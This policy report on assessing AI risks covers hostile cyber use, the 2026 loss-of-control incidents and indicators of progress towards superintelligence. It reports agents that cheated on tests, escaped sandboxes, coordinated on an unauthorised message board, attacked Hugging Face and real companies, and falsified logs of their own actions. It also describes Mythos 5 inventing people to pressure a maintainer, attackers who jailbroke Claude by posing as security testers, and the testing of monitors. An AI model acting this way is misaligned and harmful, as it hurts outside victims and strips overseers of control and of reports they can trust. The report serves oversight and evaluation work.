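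Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, has blamed hostile states for 75% of cyber-attacks on UK infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. He also told a conference that the country was handling four "nationally significant" incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But the NCSC's annual report recorded 80 in the year to August 2026, or about one and a half a week, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The two counts may use different definitions, and a minister who quoted both would have to explain the gap.

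Assessments would need separate entries for criminals and terrorists, because hostile users start with different skills. A state hacking unit may use AI to save time, while a lone extremist may use it to attempt something they could not do before.

Intent is the easiest of these judgements to take from existing intelligence work. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Terrorism might be a partial exception, since AI could lead a group to return to a plan it had dismissed as too difficult.

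Access to AI for cyber-attacks has changed quickly. In January 2024 the NCSC expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to groups with good training data. By late 2026 attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools and use the results to choose what to try next. Security professionals had built these programs to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine them with AI models that anyone can download, or with black-market access to commercial ones.

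Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security firm, found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines. Some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers, so the total is better evidence of availability than of attacks. Still, the finding suggests that an assessor should publish test results for the best downloadable model as well as for the best model overall, because most criminals can get only the downloadable one.

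### Measuring what AI adds

An official who counts attacks that "used AI" would include some in which AI made no important difference, such as one where a gang breaks into a hospital supplier with a stolen password and then asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note. As more people use AI for everyday work, more criminals will too, so the count could rise to include nearly every attack even if the number of victims never changed.

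To measure uplift, an assessor also needs to know what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Nobody can observe that in a real attack, so researchers run trials, typically assigning people at random to attempt a harmless version of a task with or without an AI model.

Take an invented trial in which 80 computing students try to break into a practice network. Of the 40 who have an AI model, 12 succeed (30%). Of the 40 who do not, six succeed (15%). AI seems to have doubled the success rate, a difference of 15 percentage points, but luck can produce large differences between small groups. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial, is:

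√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.092, or 9.2 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 18 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 33. Because that range includes zero, the trial alone cannot show uplift, but it cannot rule out a very large uplift either. If a minister told Parliament that there was "no evidence of uplift", that would be about as misleading as saying that AI doubled the success rate.

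Larger trials narrow the interval, but only slowly. With 160 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from 6 to 24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 30%, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. Recruiting them, running the trial and analysing the results could easily take longer than the six months between reports, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

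The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If its members have a search engine and last year's AI model, the trial measures what the newest model adds, whereas if they have only textbooks, it measures the effect of AI and the internet together. Experts and novices may also benefit by different amounts, so a trial with students is weak evidence of how much AI would help a state hacking unit.

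A trial that records only success or failure can miss the kind of uplift the NCSC has described. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that the frameworks let attackers do nothing a typical attacker could not already do, but that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. To measure this uplift, researchers would need to record the time and money spent on each success and the number of targets one person can attack at once.

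Trials matter even more for biological and chemical weapons because officials have few real attacks to study. Researchers can test whether AI helps people with harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those used in making a weapon, but they then have to judge how far the results apply to actual weapon-making.

### What recent cases establish

The best-known recent evidence on hostile use consists of two disclosures by developers, one attack on a government department and one statistic, none of which comes from a trial.

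| Evidence | What people observed | What they inferred | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic, 2025 | The attackers' requests to its Claude model | A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | What the group would have achieved without AI |
| Russian and Iranian operations disclosed by OpenAI, October 2026 | The operators' use of ChatGPT, and some of the material they spread | Who ran the accounts | Whether AI made the campaigns more persuasive |
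| Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026 | Fast, unauthorised activity on its systems | The attackers used AI tools | Who they were, which tools they used and what the AI did |
| Reports to the NCSC, November 2026 | More reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months | Such attacks had become much more common | The number of reports, and how victims recognised AI |

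The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes attackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security company test defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

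Anthropic could read the requests, so there is little doubt that the attackers used AI. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about who the attackers were, because the company published few technical details that other investigators could check. The 80–90% figure measures how the group divided work between AI and people, not uplift, meaning how much AI added to what the group could do. A well-staffed intelligence agency might have attacked the same 30 organisations by hand, in which case AI mainly saved it time and wages, or it might have managed only ten.

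On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed Russian and Iranian propaganda operations that had used ChatGPT. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently without its local staff knowing. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

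Both campaigns mixed AI with older methods, so it is hard to say what AI contributed. People forged documents long before chatbots existed, and the research centre may have done more than the software to make the Russian claims believable. The poor response to the Iranian comments shows that producing propaganda cheaply does not guarantee an audience.

Developers' disclosures are incomplete too, because a company sees only what people do on its own service. If it bans a group that then switches to a downloadable model, the group can carry on without appearing in the company's records. A fall in disclosed cases could therefore mean that safeguards had improved or that attackers had moved elsewhere. Companies also choose which cases to publish.

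### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pensions and most working-age benefits, detected an incident on the night of 26 November 2026 and took services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued. The department had found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal information, and it did not mention AI.

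Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of a cyber-attack on the British government indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street was more cautious that day, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. The government did not say which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns readers not to mistake the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

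A report should use the first of Burnham's two wordings. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because hackers have long used ordinary scripts to send requests faster than any person could type. Investigators would have a stronger case if they recovered an AI framework from the attackers' server, or if a developer found matching requests in its records. A log that showed the attacker reading an unfamiliar error message and changing tactics within seconds would be better evidence than speed alone, but weaker than either of those. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's November guidance tells organisations to keep comprehensive logs partly so they can recognise this kind of attack.

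Officials could record the strength of this evidence as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible", and separately record what the AI did. Based on what the government has published, the DWP attack would be "probable" at most, with the role of AI unknown. Its harm also needs careful description, because the disruption does not show how much damage the attackers were able to do. Some services were still offline a week later, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, but the department had shut them down itself to protect them.

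Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November "than in the previous six months combined", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* adds that public bodies were particularly affected. Burnham gave no totals, and the statement would be true if the NCSC had received 20 such reports in the previous six months and 21 in November. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks of all kinds in the year to August, about 150 a month.

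There is other evidence of a real increase. The NCSC had said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting attacks by these frameworks. But its warning may also have prompted some victims to look for AI, or to mention it when they reported an attack. The statistic supports the conclusion that attackers are using AI more, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

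### What AISI's tests measure

AISI tests autonomous attacks directly by placing a model in a cyber range, a practice network built for hacking exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

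Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI gave the models a connection to the network but no login details, and told them to gain administrative control of the research section without further help. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

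| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Success in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Success in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably for its fastest run. A periodic report should give the median first, because one quick run may be lucky. It should also put the number of runs next to any perfect score. A model that succeeds in five runs out of five could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as 48%. After ten out of ten, the lower limit is about 69%.

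How the models worked was as important as their score. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but the models solved the range on its first use.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of what the models could do on this range with more money or better supporting software. However, the results may overstate the danger to a defended company, because several features of the test made the attack easier.

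| Feature of the test | Likely effect, compared with an attack on a real network |
|---|---|
| The models ran without their cyber safeguards | Overstates what a user of the public version could do |
| Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching for intruders | Overstates success against an active security team |
| One Windows protection was off, and the security updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates success against well-maintained systems |
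| A configuration error let the models reach inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Overstates success |
| The network had no neglected old equipment or real users | Understates success against many ordinary organisations |
| The models had no human helper | Understates what a skilled attacker with AI could do |
| The network used no cloud services | Unclear |

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. For an organisation with no security staff on duty at night, the test may be fairly realistic.

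Human defenders are the most important thing missing from the range. AISI could add a security team and record how often the team noticed the model, how far the model had got by then, and whether the team could remove it. The median of 15.4 hours already gives defenders a rough target. A company that checks its alerts once a day would often be too late, while one that responds within an hour would have a better chance if the model's early steps set off an alert.

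More realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI tightened that access before resuming the tests, a restriction that real attackers do not face.

Zero Energy shows that a model can complete a difficult attack alone, so someone with very little skill might need only to obtain the model and give it a target. AISI did not measure uplift, so the paper does not show how much a professional hacker would gain from using the model.

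### Rating likelihood and harm

The NCSC forecast in November 2026 that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" (80–90% on the intelligence analysts' scale) to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. The forecast would be correct even if AI played a minor part in an attack that criminals would have carried out anyway. For a risk assessment, officials need to estimate the chance of an attack that causes a stated amount of harm, with and without AI.

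Officials can use the National Risk Register's method to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a cyber-attack. Suppose they judge that, without AI, there is a 10% chance that criminals will shut down several hospitals at least once in the next two years. They then estimate that AI will triple the number of attempts but leave each attempt as likely to succeed as before. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds falls from 0.9 to 0.9³, or 0.73. The chance of at least one success is then 27%, which is 17 percentage points higher than without AI and raises the likelihood score from 4 to 5.

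Defenders also use AI. Horne said on 3 November that it was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If better defences halved the success rate of each attempt, the same calculation would give about 15%, and the score would stay at 4. These inputs are rough, but publishing them would let readers see which assumption changed the score and check it against later evidence.

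The assumption that attempts are independent will often be wrong, because many organisations depend on the same software. In November several British meat suppliers found that their fridges had heated up overnight, after hackers attacked a program used by supermarkets across Europe. Nobody has publicly blamed AI for that attack. But an AI agent that found a flaw in a widely used program could exploit it at hundreds of organisations in one night, before the first victim had warned the others. In such cases, officials should estimate the harm to all affected organisations together, because a hospital can send patients to a neighbouring hospital only if that hospital's systems still work.

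## Assessing loss of control

A loss of control often involves no attacker, so officials cannot always start from known attackers and their aims, as they can when assessing hostile use. They have to combine four kinds of evidence that support quite different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents and near misses | That a behaviour is possible in practice, and how long people took to notice it | How often it happens, unless someone also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong |
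| Tests of what models tend to do (propensity) | How often a model misbehaves in the situations tested, compared with other models | What it does in situations that nobody thought to test |
| Tests of what models can do (capability) | Whether a model could escape or resist control if it tried | Whether it would try |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Whether people would notice a problem and stop it in time | Whether the same safeguards would hold against a more capable model |

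Real incidents used to be scarce. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has now documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test that OpenAI restarted on 8 July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of the exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they improvised.

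Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, found one another and reached the internet. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical in their written reasoning, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part.

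Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Disclosure came about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs.

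The explanation for the attack also changed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how OpenAI marked the exercises. Many already had the right answer, but their reasoning showed that they expected the marking software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

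OpenAI now blames a combination of cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. It is still unclear how much of this came from training. Cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI thinks agents may have learned to communicate from exercises that allowed it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

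The outside investigation could not have done so. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the earlier events in training and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

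In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The changes were small, but in future investigations an assessor can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate and should ask for a second record that the agent could not have altered.

### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. On 30 July it disclosed three, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and on 9 September it added a fourth, from January, that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's exercise was connected to the internet by mistake.

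- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
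- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. This was the January case, which took about eight months to become public.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Claude's training.

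The research model stopped the attack on its own in the original incident, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. An assessor who had only the original incident would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

### AISI's own incident, and three others

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that AISI found on 28 July in a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the incident was not an escape. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

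AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August. It could not determine when the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, which might have encouraged the agent to break the rules. However, the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

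Disclosure took longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An assessor would need to establish when OpenAI first knew of the breach. The remedy is better monitoring if OpenAI took three months to find it, or a deadline for telling the victim if OpenAI knew earlier.

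Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari links Meta's Muse Spark incident to weaknesses in test environments and access controls. Those weaknesses would explain how a model could reach a real company, but not why it attacked.

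Adding all these incidents together would be a mistake because each organization counts differently. OpenAI treats an attack by 700 agents as one incident, Anthropic counts four incidents across seven runs, and AISI counts 19 actions in ten runs. The totals also depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's rose from three to four because it found more transcripts to search, so the number in the next government report might be higher only because developers had become better at finding old cases.

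### Replaying an incident

One incident cannot show whether a model would do the same thing again. In a study published on 23 October, AISI tested this by running Mythos 5 repeatedly from a point partway through the July incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In other runs, researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

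The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often attacked even when its own reasoning described the attack as harmful. When its reasoning about a target was wrong, it always treated a real target as simulated. A model that was simply confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake, so this pattern supports AISI's view that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

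In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports. This is good evidence that the models differ. But every replay begins after the model has already gone a long way towards an attack, so 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone when it starts a new task. If the model reached that point in one run out of 40, it would go on to attack in only about 2% of all runs. A government report should give both figures or explain which one it is using.

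Replays of a different incident had a slightly different result. When Anthropic edited the transcript of the PyPI attack, modest hints that the internet was real made little difference, but Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's edits may have been less convincing, or the model may have been more committed to its plan in the July incident. One set of replays is not enough to establish what would make a model stop.

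Once researchers have built such a test, they can use it on each new model. In September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Anthropic found the opposite trend in its own models. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models always correctly wrote first that they were in a simulation, so the lower rate may not mean that they would attack real targets less often.

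### Testing models before an incident

Propensity tests can find problems before anyone is hurt, if the testers choose the right situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models, working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also checked that the models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use, which makes the result more credible than most. They acknowledge that the result applies only to the scenarios they tried.

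Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. It has since added one, but the next incident may depend on another combination of conditions that nobody has tested.

Capability tests avoid part of this problem, because a model that cannot escape is safe in that respect, whatever it tends to do. UK AISI has a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run them. Passing such a test is strong evidence that a model can escape, but failing is much weaker evidence that it cannot, partly because models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, as AISI has found.

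Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face had together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testers who examine one agent at a time could correctly conclude that it cannot break into a company and still fail to predict what several hundred will do together. A report on loss of control should therefore state whether the tests allowed agents to work together.

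Officials should also look at how a model got its score. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model cheats on an exercise, the result doesn't show that it has the skill being tested. The result belongs in the part of the report on propensities, because it shows something about how the model tends to behave.

### Would safeguards have stopped the incidents?

Developers have tested their safeguards against the 2026 incidents, with mostly encouraging results. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. None of these protections applied to the July tests, so an assessment should first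 establish where each safeguard is switched on.

The results also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so it is unsurprising that the improved version would have caught it. Even with hindsight, one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, the case that worried the company most. Better evidence comes from people who try to defeat a monitor without its designers knowing what they will attempt. An AISI team does this with developers' internal monitors. It will need to repeat these tests often because frontier models are getting harder to oversee, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

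Safeguards need to cover a developer's own use of a model as well as the product it sells. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### Relying on developers' risk reports

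A government would have reason to be cautious about using the conclusions of Anthropic's reports, which argue that its models pose little risk. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training that makes models behave as intended. METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

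When a minister reports a finding of "low risk" to Parliament, the report should also give the reason for it, which is the most important part of the review. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the finding may stop being true when the developer trains its next model, which could happen a week after the report is published. Officials should check whether the reason still holds for each major model.

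They should also ask to see what developers leave out. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support the conclusion that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting reviews that might embarrass it, and governments should be more suspicious of a developer whose reports no outsider has checked.

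METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, over the same four weeks. A government could also assess several companies together, because separate company reports cover different dates and use different methods, which makes it hard to tell whether one developer has a worse problem than another.

### Asking which controls could fail

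Tests and risk reports concentrate on the model, while safety engineers in industries such as aviation often start with the people and equipment meant to keep a system under control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these engineers' methods to an AI coding agent inside a typical AI developer. In one method, the analyst diagrams who can give orders to whom and what information each of them receives, then asks how each order could go wrong and works back to the causes.

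An order to stop an agent might come only after the agent has done harm. The warning may never have reached the person who could give the order, or it may have arrived promptly but that person had to wait for approval. In both cases, the company would lose control for a time even if all its equipment worked as designed.

OpenAI's experience fits the first explanation, because what one team saw in late May did not reach the people making decisions in July. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This shortens the wait for a decision, but it will not help if nobody receives an alert. An assessor could ask each developer how long it took to alert staff in its most recent incidents and drills, and how long staff then took to decide what to do.

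Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published safety documents identify someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. Someone with that power may exist inside each company, and a government could ask for a name. Two analysts using the method could draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and the method does not show how likely each hazard is. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards because the necessary data were not public.

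### A specimen finding

A minister could combine this evidence in a finding such as the following:

> An AI agent under test is highly likely (80–90%) to enter a real organisation's systems without permission in the next six months. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, and would lower it if six months of independently checked logs showed no such entry. We think people could still stop such an agent once they noticed it, but our confidence is low because most of the evidence comes from developers. We would revise this view if an agent kept running after a stop order.

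The finding gives a probability only for a type of event that has already happened several times. Most such events would fall into the lowest of the degrees of loss of control proposed by Stix and colleagues. The finding gives no probability for a catastrophe, because that probability cannot be estimated from the incidents of 2026. A minister who wanted to include an estimate would have to label it as expert opinion.

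Some readers will think 80–90% is too high, because developers and AISI have restricted internet access during tests since July and the new controls may work better. Others will doubt that people could still stop an agent, since OpenAI's agents were active for days before anyone at the company connected them to the attack. Both objections are reasonable, and officials could test them against the dates and times of any incidents in the following six months.

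## Assessing progress towards superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so officials have no incidents to count and must rely on indicators, which are quantities they measure the same way for each report. For each indicator, they should state the latest reading, what a change would show, the level at which the government would act, and a forecast that readers can check later. In late 2026, the best indicators give conflicting evidence about progress.

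### How long a task AI can finish

METR estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A rising figure would suggest that models can work for longer without help, which is one of the conditions for superintelligence in S. 2938.

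AISI already keeps a similar measure for hacking tasks. It has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months, and that the doubling time is getting shorter.

The measure becomes less reliable as models improve. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few harder ones to establish its upper limit. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In one of METR's *Notes*, researchers found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automated test.

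Developers can measure performance on real work instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore probably under four hours, although an older model had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that this gap between benchmark and real-work results is growing. Naam makes a good case about the level of capability, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress, so a government report should give both the level and the rate of improvement.

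### AI's share of AI research

If AI could do AI research by itself, each model might build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. ControlAI's draft of Sobel's bill treats automated AI research as an "accelerant" of superintelligence, separately from the skills a dangerous system would need.

Most of the data on this progress is available only to developers. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports figures that AISI gave the prime minister in November. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

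These figures do not show how much AI has sped up research. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A share of 26% would make research 1.35 times as fast, 50% twice as fast and 90% ten times as fast. Most of the speed-up would come when the share was already high, so a steady rise in the share could precede a sudden rise in speed. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

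An assessor can try to measure the speed of AI progress directly, as METR did inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of the question, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

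Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain does not carry over to the whole company. A minister should not quote the polls as a measure of research speed.

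METR's own estimate could also mislead, because it relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's faster progress could also have another explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. If so, its pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising. The next few readings would help show which explanation is right.

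### Trends in training

Before a developer teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains the model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how well the model does this:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower score is better. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct piece a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

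In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

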